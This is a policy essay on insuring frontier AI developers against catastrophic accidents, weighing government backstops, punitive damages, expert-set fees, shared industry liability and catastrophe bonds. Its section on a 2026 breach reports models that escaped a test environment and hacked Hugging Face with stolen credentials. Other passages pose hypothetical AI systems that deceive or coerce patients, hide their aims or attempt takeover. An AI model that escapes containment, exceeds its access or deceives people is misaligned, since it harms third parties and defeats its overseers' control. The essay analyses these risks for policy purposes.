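The case against a backstop has two premises: that insurers scrutinise a client in proportion to the loss they would bear, and that a backstop reduces that loss. If both are true, insurers with a backstop will scrutinise developers less.

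The developer with $50 billion of assets shows how large the effect could be. Its $1 billion precautions halve the 1% annual chance of the $500 billion accident, which saves the insurers of the first $20 billion of losses $100 million a year in expected claims. Under a law modelled on the terrorism act, the government might cover 80% of that layer above a $2 billion deductible. Insurers would then pay the first $2 billion and a fifth of the other $18 billion, or $5.6 billion in all, and the precautions would save them only $28 million a year.

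A backstop would probably reduce inspections in steps. If a team of engineers could persuade the developer to adopt the precautions, insurers would gain from paying the team $20 million a year under either arrangement, but they would pay $50 million only if they kept the whole layer.

An insurer with nothing to lose has no financial reason to inspect, but scrutiny is not simply proportional to an insurer's stake, because competition and the difficulty of judging safety also affect it. Cyber insurers had no federal program to absorb their ordinary losses, yet most relied on questionnaires because a stricter insurer could lose the client. Nuclear insurers send engineers to every plant although they have at most $500 million at stake.

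The direct evidence comes from terrorism insurance. Trout says the federal program has created moral hazard among insurers, citing *The effects of government intervention on the market for corporate terrorism insurance* (Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2011). Michel-Kerjan and Raschky used data on the terrorism and property policies of hundreds of companies to study how free federal reinsurance affected the cover insurers sold. They found that it made insurers spread their terrorism risks less widely and made each insurer's supply of cover depend less on how much ready money it had.

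This supports the general worry, since an insurer that expects federal help has less reason to avoid covering too many buildings that one attack could destroy. But the study measured diversification, so it doesn't show that insurers inspected buildings less. Congress has also since increased the losses that insurers must bear before federal money arrives. For AI, the study most clearly suggests that a backstop could lead insurers to cover too many businesses that rely on the same model.

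### Public money above the policy limit

A backstop that begins where the insurer's policy ends does not weaken the insurer's reason to inspect the developer, because it does not reduce the insurer's losses. If private insurers cover $20 billion and the federal government promises to pay the other $480 billion at no charge, the insurers still lose $20 billion in the disaster, and the precautions still save them $0.1 billion a year.

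This is a good answer as long as $20 billion is the most that private insurers would carry. But free government protection above some amount discourages anyone from buying private protection above it. If federal money began at $5 billion, the developer would have no reason to buy the next $15 billion of private protection, and the precautions would save its insurers only $25 million.

The loss level at which public money should begin is hard to choose because insurers sell far less cover than they apparently could. If it began at $300 million, the amount of cover OpenAI reportedly has, insurers might never develop larger policies. If it began at $20 billion, somebody would have to pay for the $19.7 billion of losses in between. A rich developer could pay that itself, and a mutual owned by the developers could help smaller ones. Congress could also raise the threshold on a fixed schedule,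 as it has raised the terrorism program's, so that insurers wouldn't have to agree to each increase.

Even a backstop placed so that insurers stay as careful as before can weaken the developer's incentive to be careful. If the government pays the whole $480 billion on the developer's behalf, the developer keeps the $50 billion it would otherwise have lost to its victims.

### Would insurers refuse without one?

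Supporters of a backstop say that without one there may be no insurance, and so no insurer to scrutinise developers. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers could bear a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, as reported in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. CSIS argues that insurers covered nuclear accidents, terrorism and pandemics only after governments agreed to pay for the worst of them. That claim overstates the history, since American insurers covered terrorism for years before 2001 without any federal promise.

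A backstop that weakened insurers' incentives could still leave them with more at stake than they have in today's market. On a $300 million policy, the precautions save the insurer only $1.5 million a year. If federal sharing persuaded insurers to sell the $20 billion layer and keep $5.6 billion of it, the precautions would save them $28 million a year, almost 19 times as much. The sharing would remove most of the scrutiny that a fully private $20 billion layer would justify, but no insurer currently sells such a layer.

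However, this defence conflicts with the case for a backstop above the policy limit. If public money covers none of the losses the insurer would have paid, it doesn't make the policy any safer for the insurer to sell. An insurer afraid of losing $2 billion on one developer will be just as afraid if the government pays the next $498 billion. To persuade that insurer to sell, the government would usually have to cover some of the $2 billion, which would also weaken the insurer's reason to inspect the developer.

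The exception is an insurer that worries about its other policies. In the earlier example of 10,000 businesses that use the same AI model, each $1 million policy costs about $110,000, mainly because the insurer must have $10 billion available. If the government paid 80% of the loss above a $1 billion deductible, the insurer would owe $2.8 billion, and each policy would cost about $31,000. Businesses that couldn't afford cover at the higher price might then buy it.

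But the same help means the insurer gains less from spreading its risk. Suppose the insurer replaces half these clients with users of a second model whose faults are independent of the first. Without federal help, the price would fall from $110,000 to about $60,000, ignoring the tiny chance that both models fail in the same year. With federal help, it would fall from $31,000 to about $22,000. Diversifying would save $9,000 a policy instead of $50,000, so the insurer would have much less reason to look for clients who use different models. Michel-Kerjan and Raschky found this effect in terrorism insurance.

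Insurers might also return to the market without federal help. A Cato Institute article questioned the federal response to the September 2001 attacks by pointing to earlier shortages, including shortages of liability insurance in the 1980s and of reinsurance after Hurricane Andrew in the early 1990s. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey predicted in May 2026 that fears about AI's insurability "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted." They expect a market to grow as it did for cyber risks, and some insurers have begun selling AI policies without federal support. But those policies are small, so they are weak evidence about whether anyone would sell a frontier developer $20 billion of cover.

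CSIS replies that if Abraham and Sharkey are right, the backstop would never pay and would cost nothing. CSIS is wrong about the cost, because a promise to pay has an expected cost even in years when the government pays nothing. If the chance of paying $480 billion is 1% a year, the expected cost is $4.8 billion a year. A thriving market for small policies wouldn't change that cost. The promise could also affect how developers behave long before anyone made a claim.

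### A rescue that everyone expects

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen in October 2025 that AI's economic effects would be so large that "the government ends up as the insurer of last resort" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025, as reported by Gizmodo). OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had caused a stir by saying she expected a federal "backstop", but she meant loans for data centres rather than payment for accidents. According to PC Gamer, Altman later denied wanting a bailout and wrote, "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail."

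Trout and colleagues argue that what companies say about this doesn't matter much, because no government can credibly promise in advance to refuse relief after a catastrophe. On this view, a backstop already exists, so charity hazard arises whether or not Congress passes a law, and the choice is between a backstop that charges and sets conditions and one that does neither. Trout thinks the nuclear and terrorism programs reduced charity hazard by leading private companies to take on more of the risk.

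But after the $500 billion accident, the government might compensate the banks and hospitals or save the developer, and this argument doesn't distinguish between the two. Compensating victims after the developer has lost everything doesn't reduce the developer's losses, so expecting it gives the developer no new reason to be careless. It could make potential victims less careful, since a hospital that expects full compensation has less reason to keep a backup that works without AI.

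Expecting the government to rescue the developer is much more dangerous. If a company is worth $1.4 trillion, as OpenAI hopes to be, precautions that halve a 1% annual chance of losing everything are worth $7 billion a year to its owners. If the owners think there is an even chance that the government would save the company and preserve their shares, those precautions are worth only $3.5 billion a year to them. The $3.5 billion difference is 35 times what the precautions save the insurers of a $20 billion layer. For the richest developers, whether shareholders expect to keep their shares after a disaster could matter far more than how insurers and the government divide the damages.

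Closer financial ties would make a refusal harder to believe. OpenAI has proposed giving the American government a 5% stake, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Altman says the purpose is to let Americans share in AI's gains. If OpenAI were valued at $1.4 trillion, the stake would be worth $70 billion, which the government would lose if it let the shares become worthless.

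In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges officials to plan now to resist demands for rescue if the AI boom collapses. He is writing about a financial crash, but his advice also applies to accidents. A law could promise compensation to victims while ruling out any payment that protected the developer's shareholders. If hospitals relied on its models, the government could find the business a new owner to keep the models running. Congress could still change its mind in an emergency, but refusing shareholders would be easier if victims' compensation didn't depend on the company's survival.

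### How the benefit of precautions is divided

The precautions in the example prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year with or without a backstop. A backstop changes who would bear that harm, and so who gains when the developer prevents it. The table assumes that insurers cover the first $20 billion and that the developer's only other cost is damages, so it leaves out lost business. In the fifth row, five developers split the next $30 billion equally before the government pays.

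| Arrangement | Insurers save | Developer saves directly | Four rivals save together | Government saves | Victims save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | $0.1 billion | $0.25 billion | 0 | 0 | $2.15 billion |
| Free backstop above $20 billion | $0.1 billion | 0 | 0 | $2.4 billion | 0 |
| The same, with 80% sharing of the insurers' layer above $2 billion | $0.028 billion | 0 | 0 | $2.472 billion | 0 |
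| Free backstop, but the government recovers the developer's $50 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.25 billion | 0 | $2.15 billion | 0 |
| Five developers share $30 billion before the government pays | $0.1 billion | $0.03 billion | $0.12 billion | $2.25 billion | 0 |
| Backstop above $20 billion with a risk-priced fee | $0.1 billion | $2.4 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If insurers pass on their whole saving through a lower premium, the developer gains the sum of the first two amounts. Without a backstop, that sum is $0.35 billion, so the developer already refuses to spend $1 billion on the precautions. A free backstop cuts the gain to $0.1 billion, so the developer would also refuse an equally effective precaution costing $0.2 billion, which it would have bought without the backstop. If the federal government shares the insurers' layer, the developer would refuse any such precaution costing more than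 $0.028 billion.

Only the risk-priced fee makes the $1 billion precautions worth buying. They cut the government's expected payment from $4.8 billion a year to $2.4 billion, and a fee that matches the expected payment passes the whole saving to the developer. A fee that ignored safety would raise money without rewarding the precautions. The calculation assumes that somebody can estimate the chance of a disaster and how much the precautions reduce it.

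Under the shared industry layer, by contrast, each of the four rivals would owe $6 billion after the disaster, so the developer's precautions are worth $30 million a year to each of them. They would gain from spending a few million dollars a year on a common inspection body, but not from paying for the precautions themselves. Rivals could benefit from exposing a dangerous competitor whether or not they shared the cost of a disaster, so a shared layer should make their complaints somewhat more frequent but not more trustworthy.

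Sharing the bill also reduces what the developer responsible has to pay. In the fifth row, that developer owes $6 billion instead of losing its whole $50 billion, so the precautions are worth only $0.03 billion to it, down from $0.25 billion. Rivals would have to be very effective inspectors to make up for this weaker incentive. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by letting the pool pay victims quickly and then recover the money from the developer responsible. Rivals would then cover only what that developer couldn't repay.

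### The charge that a backstop subsidises danger

Opponents object to protecting developers at all. The National Memo's *The Big Whine*, an opinion column, compares developers to a fertiliser company that discovers its product could kill millions of people and keeps making it. It argues that if Elon Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei really think their systems could do immense harm, they can shut them down. The column assumes they want government protection from liability, but doesn't show that all three have asked for it. Their motives don't affect its main point, which is that people who choose to do something dangerous for profit shouldn't be able to leave taxpayers with the bill.

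The example shows how a subsidy would increase dangerous work. With $20 billion of compulsory insurance and no backstop, the developer expects to pay $0.2 billion a year in premiums and lose $0.5 billion a year in assets, so it goes ahead only with work worth more than $0.7 billion a year to it. If a free government backstop protects its assets, it goes ahead with anything worth more than $0.2 billion, although the expected harm is still $5 billion. A project worth $0.4 billion would proceed only because of the backstop.

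Such a subsidy was easier to justify for nuclear power, because private companies might not have built reactors without protection. Frontier developers are spending enormous sums without a backstop, so they don't need one to persuade them to build models. A backstop might still help hospitals and small businesses adopt AI more confidently, which is CSIS's main concern.

A similar objection appears in the debate over a liability shield, a law that would limit the damages developers owe. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the industry oppose a shield on the grounds that the threat of liability makes developers manage their risks. A backstop need not have the same effect as a shield, because it can pay damages without reducing what the developer owes. But if it pays on the developer's behalf without requiring repayment, it protects the developer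 just as a shield would.

Without a backstop, victims would bear $430 billion of the losses from a $500 billion accident, after insurers paid $20 billion and the developer lost $50 billion. Some banks could absorb their losses, but a patient whose hospital couldn't treat her would have no way to recover damages from a developer with no money left. Leaving her uncompensated wouldn't make the developer more careful, because it would already have lost everything.

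This is the strongest reason to separate compensating victims from protecting the developer. The objection that a backstop subsidises danger applies to letting the developer keep its $50 billion or receive a promise worth $4.8 billion a year for free, but not to paying the patient. There is still a case for leaving large businesses with part of their losses, since a bank, for example, can decide how much to rely on one model and whether to keep a separate system ready.

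Taxpayers might reasonably object even to compensating victims, particularly those taxpayers who gained nothing from AI. But a government that expects to pay victims anyway is better off collecting something from developers beforehand. Trout and colleagues note that the government has earned modest net revenue from the nuclear scheme. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since no American nuclear accident has been large enough to require a big federal payment.

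### Terms that would keep insurers and developers careful

Public money should cover only losses above what private insurers can carry, and that threshold should rise as they become able to carry more. If insurers won't sell enough cover, an industry pool or the developers' own assets could fill the gap before taxpayers do. Lowering the threshold to what insurers offer today would be easier to negotiate but would give them little reason to offer more.

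Insurers should also keep their own layer of losses. If they won't write any cover unless the government shares that layer, a large percentage of each loss would be a better stake for them than a small fixed deductible. Suppose an insurer pays either the first $5 billion of a loss or a quarter of the whole loss. It would pay $5 billion of a $20 billion loss under either plan, so both give it the same reason to prevent the whole disaster. But only the quarter share gives it a reason to stop a $10 billion accident from becoming a $20 billion one. The fixed deductible makes it more careful about accidents below $5 billion, which happen more often. Since this insurance is meant to limit catastrophes, the percentage share seems preferable, perhaps with a modest deductible to keep routine claims out of the program.

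The government could collect its own charge before or after a disaster. It can collect an advance fee while a developer still has money, and can use the fee to reward precautions every year. A levy afterwards doesn't require estimating the odds of a disaster, and it gives the rest of the industry a reason to watch each member. But by then the developer responsible may be bankrupt, and its rivals may have lost customers and investors because of the disaster. A levy on every business with an insurance policy, like the one in the terrorism program, would be easier to collect, but businesses unrelated to AI, such as restaurants, would pay for AI companies' mistakes. An advance fee is therefore the better way to influence developers, while a levy limited to the industry could help pay for losses that the fees didn't cover.

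A government that provides a backstop can attach conditions, and Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements and transparency rules. They add that governments could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of how much a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Private insurers can't run those tests, so a backstop could improve their scrutiny. It could also weaken their scrutiny if they treated a government score as proof that a developer was safe and stopped checking what the test left out. The program could reduce that risk by requiring insurers to document their own assessments before they received any public money for a shared loss.

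If the government enforces these conditions by refusing to pay when a developer ignores a safety rule, it punishes the patients and depositors whom the backstop is meant to protect. It could instead pay them and recover the money from the developer. It should do the same when it reimburses the insurers of banks and hospitals. Those insurers can't inspect the developer's laboratory, but they could normally seek damages from the developer.

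How much the government should recover from a developer depends on the fee it charges for the backstop. If it charges nothing, it should recover whatever the developer has, since otherwise the developer would get the backstop for free. If the developer has paid a fee that reflects the risk, taking its assets as well would charge it twice for the same loss. The government could then limit recovery to developers that acted recklessly, broke the program's conditions or lied about their safety.

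The threat of having to repay the government can still be strong if it applies only to reckless developers. Suppose there is no fee, and courts would always treat omitting the $1 billion precautions as reckless. Adopting them would save the developer its full expected loss of $0.5 billion a year, twice what it saves when the government recovers from everyone. If courts recognised recklessness only half the time, the two savings would be equal. The developer would also gain from destroying evidence of what its staff knew, so the law should let the government recover its money from any developer that failed to keep the required records, even if nobody could prove recklessness.

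## Charging developers for harm beyond anyone's capacity to pay

A government can recover money from a reckless developer after a $500 billion accident, but nobody can collect damages after human extinction. Insurers with $20 billion at stake lose the same amount whether a disaster kills a hundred thousand people or everyone. Ordinary insurance can therefore reduce the largest risks only if the precautions that prevent insurable accidents happen to prevent worse ones.

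Trout and Weil both rely on this overlap. Weil argues that tighter security against model theft, stronger containment, and closer monitoring of AI agents would reduce both kinds of risk. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout gives another reason not to worry much about the part of a loss that nobody can pay. He defends his $200 billion cap by claiming that spending on safety against rare disasters is probably "inelastic", meaning that it hardly rises as the amount at stake grows.

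This is plausible if engineers know of only a few useful safeguards, since greater liability can't make a developer adopt safeguards that don't exist. But a developer can usually reduce the risk by waiting. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil says he wants a developer that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to hold its model back for six months if better tools for inspecting it are coming. When no known precaution makes a model safe, doing less is the main way to reduce the danger. Trout's claim is therefore a weaker defence of limited liability than it seems, even if he is right about care.

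Insurers also have no reason to favour the precautions that matter most for the largest risks. Suppose two safeguards cost the same. The first halves the chance that a model breaks into a bank but does nothing about a model that tries to take over the world. The second cuts the chance of a break-in by 40% and of a takeover by 90%. An insurer that can demand only one of them will choose the first.

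### The breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from trying. According to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*, the models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and moved through OpenAI's research network. They then used stolen credentials and more unknown flaws to run code on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts over a million AI models and datasets. The attack began around July 11, and Hugging Face detected it within about three days. OpenAI didn't reveal that its models were responsible until July 21.

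Weil uses the breach as evidence for the overlap, and it is fairly good evidence. Better isolation and faster detection would have limited this attack and would also help against a model that escaped and did far more damage. But the two problems may overlap less than he suggests. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that some security researchers blame a misconfigured test environment. If they are right, an ordinary inspection might have prevented the breach but would do less to stop a model that could escape from a properly configured one.

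The breach may also have cost OpenAI's insurers very little, because liability insurers pay nothing when nobody brings a claim. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked OpenAI for full records of what the models did and for $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences. He told CNN that his company, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the biggest developers, according to a Russian report of the interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026).

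A nonprofit law group did sue OpenAI in California on September 29, alleging that the company knew hundreds of its agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). A court order could change how OpenAI tests its models, but it wouldn't give an insurer a large claim to learn from.

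The overlap is much smaller for a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it. Containment wouldn't help, because the developer would have released the model on purpose. The developer would have needed a way to detect the model's hidden aims before release, and no smaller accident would have given insurers a reason to demand one.

Four proposals would charge developers for some of the risk that ordinary insurance leaves out.

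| Proposal | Who estimates the risk? | Who pays before a disaster? | Does it charge for a danger that gives no smaller warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Juries, after hearing experts | A developer that loses a lawsuit over a smaller accident | No |
| Compulsory government indemnity | Experts, through a survey | Every developer above a size threshold | Yes, if the experts foresee it |
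| Shared residual liability | Rival developers, informally | Nobody | Only if people survive to sue |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, with help from a safety index | Developers that issue bonds | Only if investors foresee it and expect to survive it |

### Punitive damages for near misses

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation for the harm done. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes using them to charge a developer for a catastrophe it risked but didn't cause.

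His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some become ill and sue. Suppose that when the developer released the system, it also had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. The developer would owe this sum on top of the patients' compensation. If its liability were capped at $200 billion, the same chance of extinction would add at most $200,000 to its expected costs, and nothing if no one survived to collect damages.

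Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share of the punitive damages in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm that no one could pay for, here $80 billion. C_P is the plaintiff's compensation, and C_T is the total expected compensation for all the harm that courts can deal with. E_P measures how much precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve this kind of injury also halve the larger danger, and 0.2 if they reduce the larger danger by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all the injuries.

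Suppose half of the compensation goes to patients the system deceived (an E_P of 1) and half to patients harmed by its arithmetic mistakes (an E_P of 0.2), for an average E_P of 0.6. The deceived patients would share about $67 billion in punitive damages and the others about $13 billion. As Weil intends, the developer would gain more from stopping the deception than from correcting the arithmetic.

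The size of the award needed depends heavily on how likely smaller accidents are to happen before a catastrophe. If only one such system in ten would lead to a lawsuit before a catastrophe, a developer facing an $80 billion award would expect to pay $8 billion. Courts would have to award $800 billion for the developer to expect to pay $80 billion. The formula makes this adjustment if C_T is the compensation the developer should have expected to pay when it released the system. But Weil suggests estimating C_T from the harm the system actually did, which would make the award too small.

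How to value a life is another difficulty. Weil notes that courts usually award less for a death than the value regulators assign to a life, because courts don't count what the life was worth to the person who lost it. He would change that rule. At $1 million a life, the $80 billion falls to $8 billion. Neither amount includes the people who would never be born, and a court that counted them could reach almost any figure.

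A jury would also need an estimate of the risk. Weil suggests that specialists test each route by which a system might cause a catastrophe. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the system could make a dangerous virus, and a one-in-10,000 chance that it would if it could, the risk from that route is one in a million. Adding up the risks from each route gives a minimum estimate, since the specialists may have missed some routes. The jury would then hear opposing experts and decide what a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time of release.

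In the AXRP interview, Weil accepts that juries would make errors but thinks the errors matter little if awards are about right on average. This holds only for developers that can pay the full award. If half of juries awarded nothing and half awarded $160 billion, the average would be $80 billion. But a developer with $50 billion would lose $25 billion on average, whereas it would lose all $50 billion if every jury awarded $80 billion.

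Trout objects that courts would estimate the risk inconsistently and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies, in a piece published by LawAI, that every policy meant to reduce AI risk depends on some estimate of how large that risk is. He is right, but other policies could make the estimate once for the whole industry, before any lawsuit. The economist Robin Hanson suggested limiting juries' discretion with a fixed formula that would raise damages according to how many warning signs on a checklist were present. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and points out that a jury would still have to decide, for instance, whether a system was improving itself.

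American law is another obstacle. Courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Constitution limits how far the award can exceed the compensation. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his paper, acknowledges that no court has based punitive damages on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make these changes. With a statute, developers would also know the rule before the first accident, whereas lawsuits could take years to establish it.

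Weil accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method can't address a danger that gives no warning. It could even encourage developers to hide a danger by training away the small misbehaviour that leads to lawsuits while leaving the underlying fault in place. Weighting awards by E_P reduces this temptation, but only in cases that reach a court, and a developer that eliminated every compensable injury would owe nothing, however dangerous its model still was.

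Hugging Face's decision not to sue is weaker evidence against the proposal than it looks, because the company could easily have found lawyers if the law had offered a share of $80 billion. It might not have deserved that much, but a legislature could send most of the award to a public fund for safety research. But the award also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can verify. For the same break-in, a jury that put the chance of extinction at one in a billion instead of one in a million would award $80 million instead of $80 billion.

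### A government fee set by experts

Trout's 2024 scheme would charge developers before any accident happened. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee for each training run, in return for a government indemnity, a promise to cover its liability for disasters too large to insure. A government agency would put a price on each type of disaster, and surveyed experts would estimate its likelihood. The fee would rise with the price multiplied by the likelihood. The government's promise is worthless if humanity goes extinct, so the part of the fee for extinction is really a tax. Trout says the whole scheme can be seen as a "Pigouvian tax", which makes people pay for the harm they risk causing others.

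The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004 for rewarding honest answers to questions whose true answer nobody can check. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. An answer earns a bonus if it is more common than the group predicted.

Suppose experts are asked whether a training run of a certain size has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. They all know that the evidence is equally likely to be bad or mild. If it is bad, 60% of them will have seen a worrying test result, and if it is mild, 20% will. An expert who has seen one concludes that the evidence is probably bad and predicts that 50% of the group will answer yes. An expert who hasn't seen one predicts 33%.

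If the evidence is in fact bad and everyone is honest, 60% answer yes, while the average prediction is about 43%. "Yes" is surprisingly common, so those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The score is the logarithm of the actual share divided by the average predicted share (a geometric average). Before the results come in, each expert can expect these scores:

| What the expert has seen | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
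|---|---|---|
| A worrying result | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Nothing worrying | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both experts do best by telling the truth, as long as they expect most of the others to do the same. The full method also rewards accurate predictions.

But a developer has a strong reason to lie. If its answer made up 1% of an average that produced an $80 billion fee, it could save about $800 million by claiming the risk was zero. Trout would either offer a bonus large enough to outweigh this or ignore a developer's answer when setting its own fee. If each developer's answer didn't affect its own fee, developers could still lower their fees by all agreeing to understate the risk, but each would gain by breaking the agreement and raising its rivals' fees. Trout would also fine collusion, reward whistleblowers and make sure independent experts greatly outnumbered developers.

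Even honest experts can be wrong. The method works best when experts share a general understanding of the problem and differ only in what they have observed, but AI experts lack that shared understanding. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median respondent put the chance of an AI-caused extinction-level event at 5%, while a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. Those estimates cover AI as a whole, not one training run, but if experts gave a single run even a 1% chance of causing extinction, the fee would be $800 trillion, several times the world's annual output. No developer would pay that, so the fee would amount to a ban.

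Lawmakers would probably choose a much lower fee, and there is a respectable argument for doing so. A model may help many people who never pay its developer, so charging the developer for all the risk could stop work whose total benefits exceed its dangers. But the reduced fee would no longer reflect the experts' estimates, even if those estimates were honest.

Trout's scheme also has a flaw he identifies in nuclear power's indemnity fee. The government once charged reactor owners based on a plant's maximum output, which gave them no reason to operate the plant more carefully. Trout recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, and his sample survey question is about models of a given size. Two developers training equally large models would then pay the same fee even if one had much better containment. The survey could cover each developer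 separately, but independent experts would know little about unreleased models.

The fees could pay for safety research. Trout would distribute some of the money through quadratic financing. Developers contribute to the projects they find useful, and the government tops up each project's total to the square of the sum of the contributions' square roots. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million. If four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, including $12 million from the government. Projects that several developers find useful get the most public money. A single developer could exploit the formula by posing as four contributors, so the government would have to check who was really paying.

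This part of the scheme could be valuable even if the fee were badly priced. Weil accepts that liability alone does little to encourage research whose benefits everyone shares, and suggests prizes and subsidies for it.

### Making rivals pay the rest

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay any damages that exceed what the responsible developer can afford. He models this shared residual liability on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the claims of a failed member. The nuclear industry's retrospective premiums work similarly but are capped.

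In the $500 billion accident, a developer with $50 billion of assets and $20 billion of insurance would leave $430 billion unpaid. Suppose its four rivals must pay the rest, and together they have enough money to do so. The $1 billion precautions that the developer won't buy would save its rivals $2.15 billion a year. The rivals would be better off even if they paid for the precautions themselves.

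Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on minimum practices and auditing one another. He suggests an antitrust exemption to remove any doubt that they may cooperate, and a mutual insurer like those large American law firms use. But if there were four equal rivals, the precautions would save each about $540 million a year, so each would prefer the other three to pay for them. If each could pay only $50 billion, their combined saving would fall to $1 billion a year, no more than the precautions cost.

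This plan is attractive because nobody has to estimate the chance of a disaster in advance. The law only has to specify how to divide the bill. The formula Friedman outlined for the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would approximate each developer's riskiness from its computing power and its revenue from AI products. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, also sets banks' fees by formula. But computing power and revenue measure size better than carelessness, so a developer with excellent safeguards and many customers could owe more than a reckless competitor with few.

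Friedman's simplest rule is that rivals pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, which preserves that developer's incentive to be careful. He would consider an exception for a company whose failure might set back safety, such as one close to a research breakthrough, but many developers could claim this. He suggests that a rescued developer repay its rivals over time, which would keep more of the cost with the company at fault. He also argues that if shared liability made some developers careless, their rivals would have more reason to watch them. They would, but they would still have to see inside a laboratory that keeps its work secret.

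The plan also depends on a court finding the first developer liable. If the law makes that difficult, rivals have little reason to fear having to pay. The threat of liability for extinction deters them no more than it deters the developer, so shared liability widens the range of disasters that someone can pay for but doesn't cover the worst ones.

### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that developers issue catastrophe bonds, as insurers already do. The developer would pay investors a yearly coupon, and a separate company would hold the investors' money as collateral. Investors could lose that money if a specified disaster occurred.

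The coupon has to cover the investors' expected loss and reward them for taking an uncertain risk. AI Frontiers assumes an expected loss of 2% a year and adds a reward of four to six times that amount, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the coupons would support $350 million to $500 million of collateral. The proposal suggests the market might reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, which is at most 1% of the $500 billion loss.

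Coupons could still reward care, because an independent index would rate each developer's safety practices and riskier developers would pay more. Suppose the chance of a payout is 1% a year and investors want the expected loss plus five times that amount for bearing the risk, so the coupon is 6%. Precautions that halve the chance would cut the coupon to 3%. A developer with about $33 billion of bonds would save $1 billion a year, enough to pay for the precautions in the running example. Without bonds, the precautions would be worth buying only if the developer had more than $200 billion to lose. The saving is large because investors demand so much for bearing the risk, but that also makes the bonds expensive, and $33 billion is far more than AI Frontiers expects the market to provide.

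The terms must also specify the event that triggers payment. A court award is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of computing power, would trigger payment faster. The trigger might even be a near miss like the Hugging Face breach, so the coupon developers pay would reflect the chance of a warning. But a developer that received the money when no victim had a claim would profit from its own failure. AI Frontiers suggests holding the money until a court confirms liability, but payment would then depend on somebody suing. A third option is to pay when AI-related losses across the industry pass some total, but then a careful developer's bonds could pay out because of losses a careless developer caused.

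Investors would also tend to lose their collateral when AI shares were falling, so they might demand a higher coupon or protect themselves by betting against technology companies. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell the bonds at a plausible price would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. A lack of buyers might also mean that investors didn't understand the risk or didn't trust the trigger.

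The coupon on an AI bond can't reflect the risk of extinction. Investors want extra interest over a government bond for outcomes in which the AI bond loses money and the government bond doesn't. Extinction would make both worthless, so a higher risk of it gives investors no reason to prefer the government bond. A 10% coupon is therefore compatible with any probability of extinction. AI Frontiers claims that its bonds would also make extinction less likely, but like ordinary insurance, they would do so only if precautions against lesser disasters also reduce the risk of extinction.

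### Taxes, licences and bans

A government could tax the computing power that developers use for training. In the AXRP interview, Weil, who once campaigned for a carbon tax, says he prefers liability for AI because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two models of the same size can differ greatly in danger. A tax on size doesn't reward the developer of the safer model. Trout's fee has nearly the same weakness if it depends only on computing power. But a tax is easy to collect and doesn't require an accident, a lawsuit or a solvent defendant. If developers don't know how to make a model safe, a charge that makes them train fewer large models may reduce the danger more than one that rewards safeguards of unknown value.

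A licensing authority can decide whether a model's risk is low enough to allow without putting a price on human survival. Suppose the limit is a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. For a model at that limit, an $80 billion fee could be more useful than a licence, because a developer would go ahead with a training run worth $100 billion but not one worth $10 billion. At one in a thousand, the fee would be $80 trillion, which no developer could pay, so charging it would have the same effect as refusing a licence. If estimates range from one in a million to one in a thousand, a licence has the advantage that the authority can make the developer rule out the higher figure before starting.

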